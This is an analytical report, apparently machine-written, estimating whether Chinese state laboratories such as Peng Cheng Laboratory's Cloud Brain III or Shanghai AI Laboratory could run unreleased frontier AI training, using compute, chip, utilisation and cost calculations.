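# Chinese national laboratories and PLA institutes as hosts for unreleased frontier AI training

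## What a frontier training run needs, and which institutions could host one

China's best-known AI models come from companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, which publish or sell most of what they train. The Chinese state also has research laboratories and military institutes with their own AI staff and large computers. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the strongest level in the world at the time. The four obvious candidates for training one without ever announcing it are Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, Shanghai AI Laboratory, Zhejiang Lab in Hangzhou, and the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) in Changsha, which belongs to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces.

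Training a model without releasing it is not unusual. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) lists unreleased models among AI companies' ordinary uses of computing power, alongside experiments and synthetic data. It would be more unusual for an institution to keep its strongest model hidden, with no product or publication. Such a run would still need the same hardware as a public one, so this section starts with its size.

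### Counting the operations

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers inside it, over and over until the model predicts its training text well. Researchers measure the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. The total over a whole run is the training compute. For a given cluster of chips:

training compute = peak speed × utilisation × seconds

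Peak speed is the chips' theoretical maximum. For clusters it is usually given in PFLOPS (10^15 operations per second, which Chinese sources shorten to "P") or EFLOPS (10^18). Utilisation is the share of that peak which the run achieves. It is always well below 100%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. For Nvidia's H800, Denain and Wu assume 15 to 35% during pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from a large body of text. The H800 has the same peak speed as the H100 but slower memory and connections.

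A cluster of 10,000 H800 cards, each with a peak of 9.89×10^14 operations per second, has a total peak of about 9.9 EFLOPS. At 25% utilisation for 90 days, it would perform about 1.9×10^25 operations. That is close to the 2.1×10^25 that Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development, estimates OpenAI used to train the original GPT-4.

Peak speed also depends on the number format. Denain and Wu put the H800 at about 1.5×10^15 operations per second with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, so a cluster's advertised EFLOPS can rise by half without any new cards. A slow cluster cannot make up for its speed by running for years, because a developer who starts later gets better chips and algorithms and overtakes it. Epoch AI therefore puts the longest worthwhile run at about nine months.

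When a developer discloses the model but not the machine, there is a shortcut:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a word or a piece of one. The 6 is the number of operations per parameter per token, about two to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four to work out how to correct it. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token, and only these active parameters count. Moonshot AI's technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) gives 32 billion active parameters, out of a trillion, and 15.5 trillion tokens. So the run took 6 × 3.2×10^10 × 1.55×10^13, or about 3×10^24 operations.

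### The yardstick in 2026

The largest training run that Epoch AI knows of is Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, at about 5×10^26 FLOP. Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP, which ends in mid-2025, has two Chinese models well above that threshold: GLM-4-Plus from Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) and Doubao-pro from ByteDance. Compute for newer Chinese models has to be estimated from their active parameters and training tokens. DeepSeek says its V4-Pro model has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on more than 32 trillion tokens. The technology site i-SCOOP reports an average of 48 billion active parameters and more than 35 trillion tokens for LongCat-2.0, from the delivery company Meituan.

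| Model | Developer | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI (US) | about 5×10^26 | Epoch AI |
| Grok-3 | xAI (US) | 4.6×10^26 | Epoch AI, "high-precision" |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic (US) | 1.5×10^26 | Epoch AI, "speculative" |
| GLM-4-Plus | Zhipu AI (China) | 3.6×10^25 | Epoch AI, "low-precision" |
| Doubao-pro | ByteDance (China) | 2.5×10^25 | Epoch AI, "high-precision" |
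| LongCat-2.0 | Meituan (China) | about 1.0×10^25 | shortcut, pretraining only |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | DeepSeek (China) | about 9.4×10^24 | shortcut, pretraining only |

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, is probably bigger. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) reports that it has 104 billion active parameters and was the largest open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download) released up to that point. Assuming Moonshot used as many tokens as Meituan did, training K3 would have taken about 2.2×10^25 FLOP.

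The American figures in the table are out of date too. Grok 4 came out in July 2025, and Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A year of that growth from Grok 4 would give 2.5×10^27. That may be too high, because xAI used an unusually large amount of compute for the results it got. A rough guess is that the largest American runs of 2026 are somewhere above 10^27.

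All of these numbers are uncertain. When a developer discloses nothing, Epoch AI often estimates its model's training compute from benchmark scores. When Epoch AI tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and its estimate for DeepSeek-V2 was 4.6 times too high. In its larger database, Epoch AI treats a "Confident" entry as accurate to within a factor of 3 and a "Speculative" one to within a factor of 30. It also says its coverage may be worse for Chinese models than for others. Its list of large models includes only those that someone has publicly disclosed. A secret run of any size would be missing from it, so the absence of a PLA model from the list is not evidence for or against the existence of one.

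Even so, these errors are too small to explain a gap of ten times or more between the two countries. The gap also fits what is known about hardware. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that the typical Chinese developer has roughly a tenth of the compute of the American leaders, and that the gap in training compute has grown, though not dramatically.

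To match the largest known training runs by Chinese companies, a state laboratory needs about 1 to 4×10^25 FLOP. At 25% utilisation over 90 days, that requires a cluster of 5 to 20 EFLOPS, or 5,000 to 21,000 H800-class cards. Matching Grok 4 at the same utilisation and over the same period requires about 260 EFLOPS, or 260,000 such cards. The American runs of 2026 probably used more compute than Grok 4.

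The lower bar matters because capability does not depend on compute alone. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1, which came close to OpenAI's o1 on some benchmarks, took 4×10^24 FLOP to train, and speculatively puts o1 at 4×10^25. One way a follower can save compute is to train on the outputs of stronger models, loosely called distillation. Epoch weakly guesses that this makes a tenfold gap several times smaller but does not close it. A laboratory that meets only the lower bar could therefore train a model that is strong by ordinary standards but still behind the best.

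### What the final run leaves out

The shortcut covers only pretraining, so the 9.4×10^24 figure above excludes all later training. In reinforcement learning, which follows pretraining, the model attempts tasks and the developer strengthens whatever led to success. Most of this work is generating answers, which keeps chips less busy than pretraining does, so the same number of operations takes more machine time. For V4, DeepSeek first trained separate specialist models for different domains, partly with reinforcement learning, and then merged them into one model.

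The model's error can also jump suddenly during a run, and engineers then have to go back to an earlier saved copy and lose the work done since. Large runs often have such rollbacks, but i-SCOOP reports that Meituan's had none.

The biggest addition is the work that comes before the final run. Denain and Wu compared three companies' spending on research computing with the cost of the final runs for their released models. The final runs made up 9.6% of the total at OpenAI and, among Chinese developers, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The whole programme therefore cost about four to ten times as much as the final runs. The multiple is probably smaller when measured in operations, because experiments use chips less efficiently. A follower should need fewer experiments, because the leaders have already shown what works. MiniMax's higher share fits that expectation, but Z.ai's is close to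 OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

In the same article, Denain and Wu assume that one H800 costs $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. At 25% utilisation, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 11 million card-hours and would cost roughly $17 million to $34 million, and the programme around it perhaps $75 million to $350 million. Actual budgets fall within that range. MiniMax spent $141 million on research computing in about a year, and Z.ai spent $216 million. A run the size of Grok 4 would cost fifty times as much as the 10^25 FLOP run, or $0.8 billion to $1.7 billion before any experiments. The cost would differ for a state laboratory that bought Huawei cards instead of renting Nvidia ones, but hardly by an order of magnitude.

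A laboratory that does not release its models has an advantage over a company because it needs no computing power to serve customers. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI split its computing power in 2025 about equally between research and serving users.

### National, local and military institutions

The label "national laboratory" causes confusion. Strictly, it refers to a small top tier of laboratories that the central leadership approves one by one. Below them are several hundred state key laboratories, most of them inside a university, institute or company, and translators often render their title as "national key laboratory". Provinces and cities have also founded large laboratories, which often describe themselves as part of the country's strategic scientific strength. That phrase sounds national but is not a legal status. There seems to be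 no complete public list of the top tier.

Competition between governments produced the local laboratories. In 2017 China's cabinet, the State Council, published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes how provinces and cities responded with their own AI strategies, built research parks and offered generous subsidies, each hoping to become the national hub. Three of the four candidates date from these years.

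Zhejiang Lab, a provincial laboratory, is the clearest case. The Zhejiang provincial government, Zhejiang University and Alibaba founded it in 2017, and the province is its main backer and supervisor.

Shanghai AI Laboratory opened in 2020 with the backing of the Shanghai municipal government. It is what Chinese officials call a new-type research institution, which has more freedom than a university in hiring and pay. It is safer to describe it as a city-backed laboratory with a national role than as a national laboratory, the term foreign writers often use.

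Guangdong province and the city of Shenzhen set up Peng Cheng Laboratory in 2018 as a provincial laboratory, and Shenzhen has paid much of the cost. The central leadership later approved it as a national institution for network communications, and its name in Chinese official texts is now "Peng Cheng National Laboratory". Of the four, it has the best claim to be a national laboratory in the strict sense, though it still depends heavily on Shenzhen.

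NUDT is funded by the military and answers to the Central Military Commission, the Communist Party and state organ that commands the armed forces. It began as a military engineering institute that the PLA opened in Harbin in 1953, and it has had its present name since 1978. The Academy of Military Sciences, the PLA's main research academy, also answers to the Commission, and neither institution has to satisfy a city government or a corporate founder.

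A company and a state laboratory can share a training run, so legal status does not settle who trains a given model. *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022) records that Baidu and Peng Cheng Laboratory jointly launched ERNIE 3.0 Titan, a language model with 260 billion parameters, in 2021. Which of the two counts as the host, the institution in whose name and on whose machines the training takes place, is a matter of judgement. The paper lists institutions for outsiders to monitor, and it acknowledges that it may have missed some transformative development in a provincial laboratory.

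Military-civil fusion is China's policy of sharing technology, people and facilities between civilian and military bodies. The policy allows a civilian laboratory to work for the PLA and a military university to use civilian computers, so the organisation that formally owns a host may not be the one that eventually uses the model trained there.

### Five requirements

A host needs compute, chips, skilled people, money and secrecy. It must be able to reserve a cluster for months, and that cluster must be working, not just announced, with at least 5 EFLOPS for the lower bar and hundreds for the upper bar. American export controls restrict which chips Chinese buyers can get, especially military buyers. Domestic chips are now a real alternative at the lower bar. Meituan trained LongCat-2.0 from scratch on 50,000 of them, according to The Standard's *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on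 domestic chips* (June 2026). The host also needs engineers who can keep tens of thousands of chips working on one job, and in China the people with that skill are mostly at companies. Its budget has to cover failed attempts as well as the final run. To keep the run secret, the host needs permission from its funder, a reason to want secrecy, and some chance that suppliers, staff and foreign analysts will not reveal it.

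## Peng Cheng Laboratory and its Cloud Brain clusters

Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen has built three large AI computers since 2019, all called Cloud Brain. Only the newest, Cloud Brain III, is big enough for a training run at the lower bar of 1 to 4×10^25 FLOP. Its first 10 EFLOPS went into trial operation in October 2026, and the rest is still under construction.

### The three machines

Cloud Brain I, from 2019, ran on Nvidia chips. The laboratory's director, Gao Wen, later put its speed at 120 PFLOPS, according to China Economic Review's *Huawei chip chosen by state-backed lab to power AI computer*. Running for 90 days at 30% utilisation, it would have performed about 2.8×10^23 operations, less than 3% of the lower bar.

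The laboratory developed Cloud Brain II with Huawei, using Huawei's processors. Shenzhen Daily's *Cloud Brain II to start computing test* reported in September 2020 that the machine had just moved into 3,011 square metres of an industrial park in the Nanshan district, and that its developers hoped to reach 1,000 PFLOPS. The cluster reached that target with 4,096 Ascend 910 chips, each with a peak of 256 TFLOPS (2.56×10^14 operations per second), or about 1.05 EFLOPS together. In ninety days at 30% of peak, it would perform about 2.4×10^24 operations, a little less than Moonshot needed to pretrain Kimi K2.

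Gao announced Cloud Brain III in November 2023. Caixin's *State-Backed Lab Picks Huawei Chip to Power Mega AI Computer in China* (2023) reported that it would use Huawei's new Ascend 910C and reach up to 16,000 PFLOPS, which the laboratory thought would probably make it the largest AI computing platform in the world. The laboratory expected to have it ready in late 2024 or early 2025. That left little room for delay, because the 910C had a target release date of early 2025, more than a year after the announcement, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*.

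The next milestone came at a computing conference in Shenzhen on 15 and 16 October 2026. *鹏城云脑Ⅲ”10000P国产算力上线试运行* (2026), an article on the infrastructure news site 睿思网, reports that 10,000 PFLOPS of domestic computing power had entered trial operation and that the project was now "building while operating". The full 16,000 PFLOPS is still a target. *深圳“鹏城云脑Ⅲ”存储性能登全球榜首* (2026), a June report from the newswire 财联社, gave that figure as the speed of the completed machine. So the laboratory has about five eighths of the computing power it announced, more than a year and a half late.

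By then the machine was no longer exceptional, even in Shenzhen. Global Times' *Shenzhen powers up new intelligent computing cluster* (2026) describes a separate 11,000-PFLOPS cluster, also built entirely with Chinese chips, that the city switched on in March. Meituan probably used a much larger cluster for its 50,000-card run for LongCat-2.0.

### What the 10,000 PFLOPS could mean

The October article doesn't specify the chip, the card count or the number format. The format makes the biggest difference. Huawei rates its newer Ascend 950 at 1 PFLOPS with 8-bit numbers and 2 PFLOPS with 4-bit numbers. Chips usually run at about half their 8-bit speed with 16-bit numbers, which are the safer choice for training.

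The article does mention a "supernode" design, in which the connections between many cards are so fast that the cards can work almost like one computer. Huawei sells its newest chips in this form. It showed a supernode of 1,024 Ascend 950 cards at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2026, with a peak of 1 EFLOPS in 8-bit and 2 EFLOPS in 4-bit, according to the newspaper reporter 杨 (2026) in *WAIC 2026“超节点”密集登场 国产AI基础设施迈向系统级竞争时代*. Ten of these would have a theoretical peak of 10 EFLOPS in 8-bit.

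The table shows what the headline figure would imply under different assumptions. The 16-bit speeds are approximate. The 910C's 0.8 PFLOPS is a commonly cited figure, and the 950's 0.5 PFLOPS is half its 8-bit rating.

| Chip and format assumed | Peak per card | Cards for 10 EFLOPS | Cards for 16 EFLOPS | 16-bit speed of the "10 EFLOPS" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C, 16-bit | 0.8 PFLOPS | 12,500 | 20,000 | 10 EFLOPS |
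| Ascend 950, 16-bit | 0.5 PFLOPS | 20,000 | 32,000 | 10 EFLOPS |
| Ascend 950, 8-bit | 1 PFLOPS | 10,000 | 16,000 | 5 EFLOPS |

The planned total of 16,000 PFLOPS seems more likely to be a 16-bit figure than an 8-bit one. It has not changed since 2023, when the plan was to use the 910C. That chip handles 8-bit integers, but Tom's Hardware lists no 8-bit floating-point format for it. However, the laboratory could have switched to the Ascend 950 during the delay and kept the same total as an 8-bit figure. The machine would then reach only 8,000 PFLOPS in 16-bit.

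### What 90 days would produce

Take the favourable reading first: 10 EFLOPS in 16-bit, the whole machine working on one job, and 30% utilisation, which Huawei has reached on an older cluster. Ninety days is 7.8 million seconds, so

10^19 × 0.30 × 7.8×10^6 ≈ 2.3×10^25 operations.

The completed machine, at 16 EFLOPS, would perform about 3.7×10^25 in the same time.

| Case | Operations |
|---|---|
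| 10 EFLOPS, 30% utilisation, 90 days, whole machine | 2.3×10^25 |
| Same, but at 18.9% utilisation | 1.5×10^25 |
| Same, but half the machine serves other users | 1.2×10^25 |
| Same, but only 5 EFLOPS in 16-bit | 1.2×10^25 |
| Same, but for 180 days | 4.7×10^25 |
| 16 EFLOPS, 30%, 90 days | 3.7×10^25 |
| 16 EFLOPS, 30%, nine months | 1.1×10^26 |
| 5 EFLOPS, 18.9%, 90 days, half the machine | 3.7×10^24 |

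The first case would use about as much compute as is estimated for Moonshot's Kimi K3, and more than twice the pretraining compute of DeepSeek-V4-Pro or LongCat-2.0. The laboratory would stay above 10^25 FLOP after any one of the three setbacks, but all three together would reduce its total to about the level of DeepSeek-R1.

None of the cases reaches the upper bar. Grok 4 took about 21 times as much compute as the first case would provide. At 30% utilisation, matching Grok 4's compute would take more than five years at 10 EFLOPS and more than three on the completed 16-EFLOPS machine. Even a nine-month run on the completed machine, about the longest that Epoch AI considers worthwhile, would provide less than a quarter of Grok 4's compute.

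Assuming a single run also overstates what the machine could train, because it leaves no compute for experiments. At 30% utilisation, Cloud Brain III's first 10 EFLOPS would perform about 9.5×10^25 operations in a year. If the laboratory divided these as the three companies in Denain and Wu's comparison divided their spending, its final run would get 0.9 to 2.1×10^25. That would be enough for one model a year near the bottom of the lower bar, with no compute left for other users. The laboratory could move some small experiments to Cloud Brain II, but that would add only about a tenth to the total.

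### What the laboratory has trained

The best-documented large model from the Cloud Brain machines is PanGu-α, a Chinese language model with 207 billion parameters. A joint team from Huawei and the laboratory trained it in 2021 on 2,048 Ascend 910 chips, half of Cloud Brain II. *PanGu-α* (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, 2021) describes how the team collected nearly 80 terabytes of raw text and reduced it to 1.1 terabytes. As far as the team knew, the model was the largest Chinese language model up to that time.

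The paper has no total for training compute, but its data table allows an estimate. For each source of text, the table lists the number of tokens and how many times the model went through them. The model saw 85% of 176.2 billion tokens of web text, for example, and went 3.65 times through 25.8 billion tokens of public datasets. All five sources together come to about 3.2×10^11 tokens. PanGu-α is not a mixture of experts, so every parameter counts:

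6 × 2.07×10^11 × 3.2×10^11 ≈ 4×10^23 operations.

This figure is rough and may well be too high. The same table lists each source's share of the training text, and those shares do not match the number of passes. The share for e-books, for example, would imply a total of only about 10^11 tokens and compute of about 1.3×10^23. A low total would fit the paper's description of the model as under-trained, and the model's error was still falling when training stopped.

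Even the higher estimate is only about a sixth of what all of Cloud Brain II could have done in 90 days. Cloud Brain III, at 10 EFLOPS and 30% utilisation, could repeat the run in a day and a half. One reason for the small total is that Zeng and colleagues cut the run from 2,048 chips to 1,024 partway through to free the rest for other experiments. They did this even though PanGu-α was the flagship project on a new machine.

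Two later models were of similar size: ERNIE 3.0 Titan, the joint model with Baidu, and Pengcheng Mind (鹏城·脑海), a model of about 200 billion parameters that the laboratory presented in 2023. Using all of Cloud Brain II for 90 days at 30% utilisation, the laboratory could have trained Pengcheng Mind on about two trillion tokens. Moonshot trained Kimi K2 on more than seven times as many.

No training run on Cloud Brain III seems to have been publicly documented yet, but the machine is too new for that to mean much. A 90-day run that started on the day of the October announcement would not finish until mid-January 2027. For now, the evidence from finished models stops at Cloud Brain II, and the laboratory would have to go about ten times beyond anything Cloud Brain II could do in 90 days.

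### Whether Ascend chips can carry a long run

The 30% utilisation figure used above comes from Huawei. *Pangu Ultra MoE* (2025) describes training a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters, 39 billion of them active, on about 6,000 Ascend chips. Huawei's Pangu team started at 18.9% utilisation on about 4,000 chips, processing 610,000 tokens per second. It reached 30.0% on about 6,000 chips, processing 1.46 million tokens per second, 2.4 times as many.

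The team first looked for a model shape that suited the hardware. Ascend chips are fast at arithmetic relative to their memory and network bandwidth, so they do better with wide layers, which need more arithmetic for each number moved. Testing every shape on the real cluster was impractical, so the team wrote a simulator, used it to compare about 10,000 configurations, and chose a model with 61 layers. In the simulation, this model trained nearly 15% faster than an otherwise identical one with 66 layers. The simulator predicted that one forward and backward pass through the model would take 15.5 seconds, and it took 17.2 seconds on the real cluster.

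Most of the remaining work aimed to reduce the time chips spent idle. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token has to travel to the chips that hold its experts, and connections between servers are much slower than those within a server. The team first copied tokens between servers, then sorted them within each server. It also scheduled calculations to run during the transfers, so that 95% of the communication time overlapped with computation.

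Dividing the model's layers into 16 sequential stages also caused waiting, because later stages have nothing to do until they receive output from earlier ones. The team cut this idle time from 19.0% to 10.5% by splitting each stage into two smaller parts.

Memory was also limited. The usual remedy is to discard the intermediate results of whole layers and recalculate them later, which takes extra time. The team recalculated only results that took up a lot of space but needed little computation to redo, and moved some others into the servers' ordinary memory.

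The biggest single gain came from the ordinary processors that send instructions to the Ascend chips. When one of them fell behind, the whole cluster had to wait for it. The team removed points where the chips had to stop for one another, and tied processes to fixed processor cores. The gains added up as follows:

| Change, added to those above it | Utilisation compared with the starting point |
|---|---|
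| Selective recalculation and use of ordinary memory | +15.8% |
| Calculation during communication | +28.6% |
| Fixes to the ordinary processors | +49.2% |
| Merging of small operations into larger ones | +58.7% |

The team also moved experts between chips when it predicted that some chips would get too many tokens, and it credits this change with a 10% relative improvement.

These are mostly software fixes, so Peng Cheng could reuse them if Huawei shares the code. The resulting model was good for its time. On the 2024 questions of AIME, an American mathematics competition, it scored 81.3%, compared with 79.8% for DeepSeek-R1. On the programming test LiveCodeBench, it scored 64.3%, compared with 65.9% for R1.

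The 30% utilisation is not directly comparable with the estimates for other Chinese models, which come from the shortcut based on parameters and tokens. By that shortcut, 1.46 million tokens per second is 3.4×10^17 operations per second. The 6,000 chips had a peak speed of at least 1.5×10^18 operations per second if each was no slower than the original Ascend 910, so utilisation by this measure is at most 22%. Huawei probably also counted work that the shortcut leaves out, such as comparing each token with the earlier ones in a long text. At 22%, Cloud Brain III's 90-day total falls from 2.3×10^25 operations to about 1.7×10^25, which is still within the lower bar.

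The measured speed provides another check that doesn't require a peak figure. At 1.46 million tokens per second, Huawei's cluster would process about 11 trillion tokens in 90 days. It would need more than eight months to process the 32 trillion that DeepSeek used for V4-Pro, and longer still for a model with as many active parameters as V4-Pro. Peng Cheng therefore needs a much larger cluster than the one Huawei described, and must keep it running.

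A cluster with more cards also breaks down more often. If each card failed once in five years on average, a cluster of 12,500 would lose one every three and a half hours. Each time, the engineers would have to replace or bypass the card and restart from the last saved copy. Huawei's 30% measures how fast the chips work only while the job is running, so a laboratory that loses a tenth of its time to failures also loses a tenth of its total computation.

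Other Ascend users have had mixed results. DeepSeek reportedly could not complete a successful training run of its planned R2 model on Ascend chips, even with Huawei engineers on site. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model* lists the reported causes as unstable performance, slow connections between chips and gaps in Huawei's software. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training.

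The same article covers a more successful case from Shenzhen in 2026. A group that included Huawei, local research institutes and the Shenzhen campus of Harbin Institute of Technology adjusted all 1.6 trillion parameters of DeepSeek-V4-Pro on at least 1,000 Ascend 910C chips. Peng Cheng was not part of the group. The work was post-training, a much smaller job than pretraining. The group did not report benchmark results, efficiency or how long the work took, so it is hard to tell how well the chips performed.

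Meituan's training of LongCat-2.0 is better evidence that Chinese chips can sustain a long training run. If its 50,000 cards were not Ascends, the run shows less about Peng Cheng's hardware, but it still shows that a Chinese developer can manage a domestic cluster several times the likely size of Cloud Brain III. Peng Cheng also has an advantage over DeepSeek because it has been building machines with Huawei since 2020.

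The laboratory could more easily start with a model that someone else has trained. DeepSeek publishes the parameters of its main models. Continued pretraining of V4-Pro on another five trillion tokens would take 6 × 4.9×10^10 × 5×10^12, or about 1.5×10^24, operations. Cloud Brain III could do that in about six days at 30% utilisation, or eight at 22%. Most of the resulting model's ability would come from DeepSeek's training, but private data might make it better than the original in the areas the laboratory cared about.

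### A storage record and a state prize

Cloud Brain III set a world record for storage performance before its 10 EFLOPS of computing capacity were in operation. On 24 June 2026, at a supercomputing conference in Hamburg, it came first in the IO500, which ranks storage systems by how fast they read, write and find files. Its score of 603,334 points led both the overall list and the list for research systems. The state newspaper 科技日报, in *603334分，斩获双料第一* (2026), reports a combined bandwidth of more than 100 terabytes per second and support for 512 nodes in a single cluster.

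Fast storage helps a training run mainly by letting engineers save copies of the model quickly, so they can save often and lose little work after each failure. PanGu-α alone took about 750 gigabytes to store, and its full state during training took several times more. For a model with a trillion parameters, a saved copy might be 15 to 20 terabytes. Writing one at 100 terabytes per second would take a fraction of a second, although in practice the rest of the system would be slower.

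But the IO500 does not test AI chips. A cluster could top the list with very few of them, and the 512 nodes do not indicate how many cards Cloud Brain III has. The record shows that an important part of the machine was installed and working in June. The laboratory has published no comparable test of how fast the machine trains a model.

On 8 July 2026 the Cloud Brain project won a first prize in the State Science and Technology Progress Award. Peng Cheng was the lead institution, and its partners included Huawei, Peking University and Tsinghua University. The project's main achievements were the older machine, Cloud Brain II, and the software to run it. In *国产智算系统研制取得重大创新*, the journalist 熊 (2026) describes Cloud Brain II as the first very large AI computing system made entirely in China.

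The article calls the system's data throughput and large-scale AI computing "internationally leading" (国际领先), but its large-scale parallel training only "internationally advanced" (国际先进), a lower grade in Chinese technical appraisals. Parallel training is the ability to make thousands of chips work on one model, and it is the skill that matters most for a frontier run.

The prize is good evidence that the laboratory can design a large system that others want to copy. According to 熊, 25 computing centres in Beijing, Wuhan and elsewhere have followed its lead. The prize does not show that the laboratory has trained a strong model recently, since Cloud Brain II is a 1-EFLOPS machine from 2020.

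### Who else uses the machines

The same article credits the project with supporting the training and use of more than half of China's domestic large models, including Spark from the speech-technology company iFlytek and Jiutian from the telecoms operator China Mobile. These companies probably use the project's technology rather than the laboratory's own Cloud Brain machine, since the article also describes iFlytek, China Mobile and others as having built more than ten Ascend clusters of their own, each with at least 10,000 cards.

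Among outside users, only the laboratory's partners have clearly worked on its models. Huawei helped build Cloud Brain II, and its engineers trained PanGu-α there, using Huawei's ModelArts cloud platform to manage the run and assign the chips. Baidu was the partner for ERNIE 3.0 Titan. Smaller users come from universities and OpenI, an open-source community through which the laboratory gives researchers computing time on Cloud Brain.

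Cloud Brain III will also have a broad set of users. 财联社 reports that it is the only Shenzhen facility on the national list of major science facilities for the 2021–2025 five-year plan. Its official purposes include research on neural networks with trillions of parameters, so a very large training run would fit its public mission. But 睿思网 also reports that it will serve scientific research and become a core node of the China Computing Network, a project to link computing centres across the country so that users can use them remotely.

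The laboratory and the governments that fund it decide how much of the machine one job can use. If they gave a single project half of the first 10 EFLOPS, 90 days at 30% utilisation would still yield 1.2×10^25 operations. To give it all 10 EFLOPS, they would have to turn other users away for three months or wait for the last 6 EFLOPS to be added. The wait could be long, since Epoch AI finds that a shortage of high-bandwidth memory limits how many chips Huawei can make.

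## Shanghai AI Laboratory and Zhejiang Lab

Shanghai AI Laboratory has released much larger models than Peng Cheng Laboratory, including one with a trillion parameters. Since 2025, however, it has built its largest models on models that companies had already trained, and its own share of the known computation is well below the lower bar of 1 to 4×10^25 FLOP. Zhejiang Lab works similarly on a smaller scale, mainly in earth science and astronomy.

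### From InternLM to Intern-S2

The Shanghai laboratory released its first large language model, InternLM, with the AI company SenseTime in 2023. The model had 104 billion parameters, all of them active, and the developers trained it from scratch on 1.6 trillion tokens. The training took about 1.0×10^24 operations and still seems to be the laboratory's largest known run from scratch. The next two generations were smaller. InternLM2 (2024) had at most 20 billion parameters, and InternLM3 (January 2025) had 8 billion.

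The laboratory then changed its approach. The technical report *Intern-S1* (2025) describes how the team started from Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, a mixture-of-experts model, to save computing power and concentrate on science. The team added its own vision encoder, which converts images into a form the language model can process, and trained the combination on another 5 trillion tokens, more than half of them scientific. It also had to choose between Alibaba's raw pretrained model and the version already trained to follow instructions. In tests with a small model, the two performed about equally, except in programming, where the instruction-trained version did better.

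Intern-S1-Pro, released in February 2026, started from Intern-S1 and so also descends from Alibaba's model. The Intern-S2 family followed later that year. Shanghai AI Lab's *Intern-S2-Preview* model card states that the 35-billion-parameter version continues from Alibaba's Qwen3.5. There is strong but indirect evidence that the main version, with 397 billion parameters, does too. It is the same size as Qwen3.5-397B, and the technical report *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026) mentions Gated DeltaNet layers, a less common component that Qwen3.5 also has.

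The laboratory still trains some models from scratch, but only small ones. The laboratory's *Intern-S2-Mobius* (2026) introduces an architecture in which all layers share one large store of knowledge instead of each having its own. A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way needed only 63% as much data as a conventional one to reach the same score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. To test the idea at a larger size, the researchers switched to Qwen3.5-35B, citing the "prohibitive cost of pre-training from scratch".

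The newest model, Atria Dawn Preview, uses a different base model. According to *Atria Dawn* (2026), its developers built it on a 744-billion-parameter model from Z.ai. Their contact addresses are at Fudan University in Shanghai, but the model is on the laboratory's download page, so it is probably a joint project.

The table shows the laboratory's own pretraining compute, using 6 × active parameters × tokens.

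| Model | Year | Starting point | Active parameters | Tokens | Laboratory's compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM | 2023 | from scratch | 104 billion | 1.6 trillion | 1.0×10^24 |
| InternLM2-20B | 2024 | from scratch | 20 billion | up to 2.6 trillion | up to 3×10^23 |
| InternLM3-8B | 2025 | from scratch | 8 billion | 4 trillion | 1.9×10^23 |
| Intern-S1 | 2025 | Qwen3-235B (Alibaba) | 22 billion for text | 5 trillion | 6.6×10^23 |
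| Intern-S1-Pro | 2026 | Intern-S1 | 22 billion | 6 trillion | 7.9×10^23 |
| Mobius, small | 2026 | from scratch | 1 billion | 1 trillion | 6×10^21 |
| Mobius, large | 2026 | Qwen3.5-35B (Alibaba) | 3 billion | 1 trillion | 1.8×10^22 |
| Intern-S2-Preview-397B | 2026 | probably Qwen3.5-397B (Alibaba) | probably 17 billion | unknown | unknown |
| Atria Dawn Preview | 2026 | 744-billion-parameter model (Z.ai) | probably 40 billion | unknown | unknown |

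The training run for Intern-S2-Preview-397B was probably not very large, although its token total is missing. If the model has 17 billion active parameters, training on even 10 trillion tokens would take only 1.0×10^24 operations.

### How Intern-S1-Pro reached a trillion parameters

Intern-S1-Pro is less of a frontier-scale project than its size suggests, because Shanghai AI Laboratory got most of the extra parameters by copying. The technical report *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) describes quadrupling the number of experts to 512. The router, which picks the experts for each token, still chooses only eight, so the number of active parameters stayed at about 22 billion and each token took about as much computation as before.

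Copying experts can severely degrade a model if the router then chooses the wrong ones. The team divided the 512 experts into eight groups, with the router picking one from each, and arranged the copies so that every group contained experts that had ranked first or second before the expansion. The team tested this arrangement on a 30-billion-parameter model for 2,000 training steps, and the expanded model did slightly better than the original. When the team instead spread the experts that had ranked first to eighth across the groups, performance fell by more than 20 points. Copies in different groups behave alike at first but diverge as training continues.

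Placing each group on its own chip also gives all eight chips the same amount of work, so none receives so many tokens at once that it runs out of memory. The team reports that training was only about 20% less efficient than for Intern-S1, which is a quarter of the size.

The team then trained the expanded model on 6 trillion tokens:

6 × 2.2×10^10 × 6×10^12 ≈ 7.9×10^23 operations.

This is about a quarter of what Moonshot used to pretrain Kimi K2, another trillion-parameter model, and about a thirteenth of the low end of the lower bar. About 410 H800 cards running at 25% utilisation could do this much computation in 90 days. It would cost $1.3 million to $2.7 million at the rental prices Denain and Wu assume. A laboratory with thousands of cards could fit a job of this size into its normal schedule.

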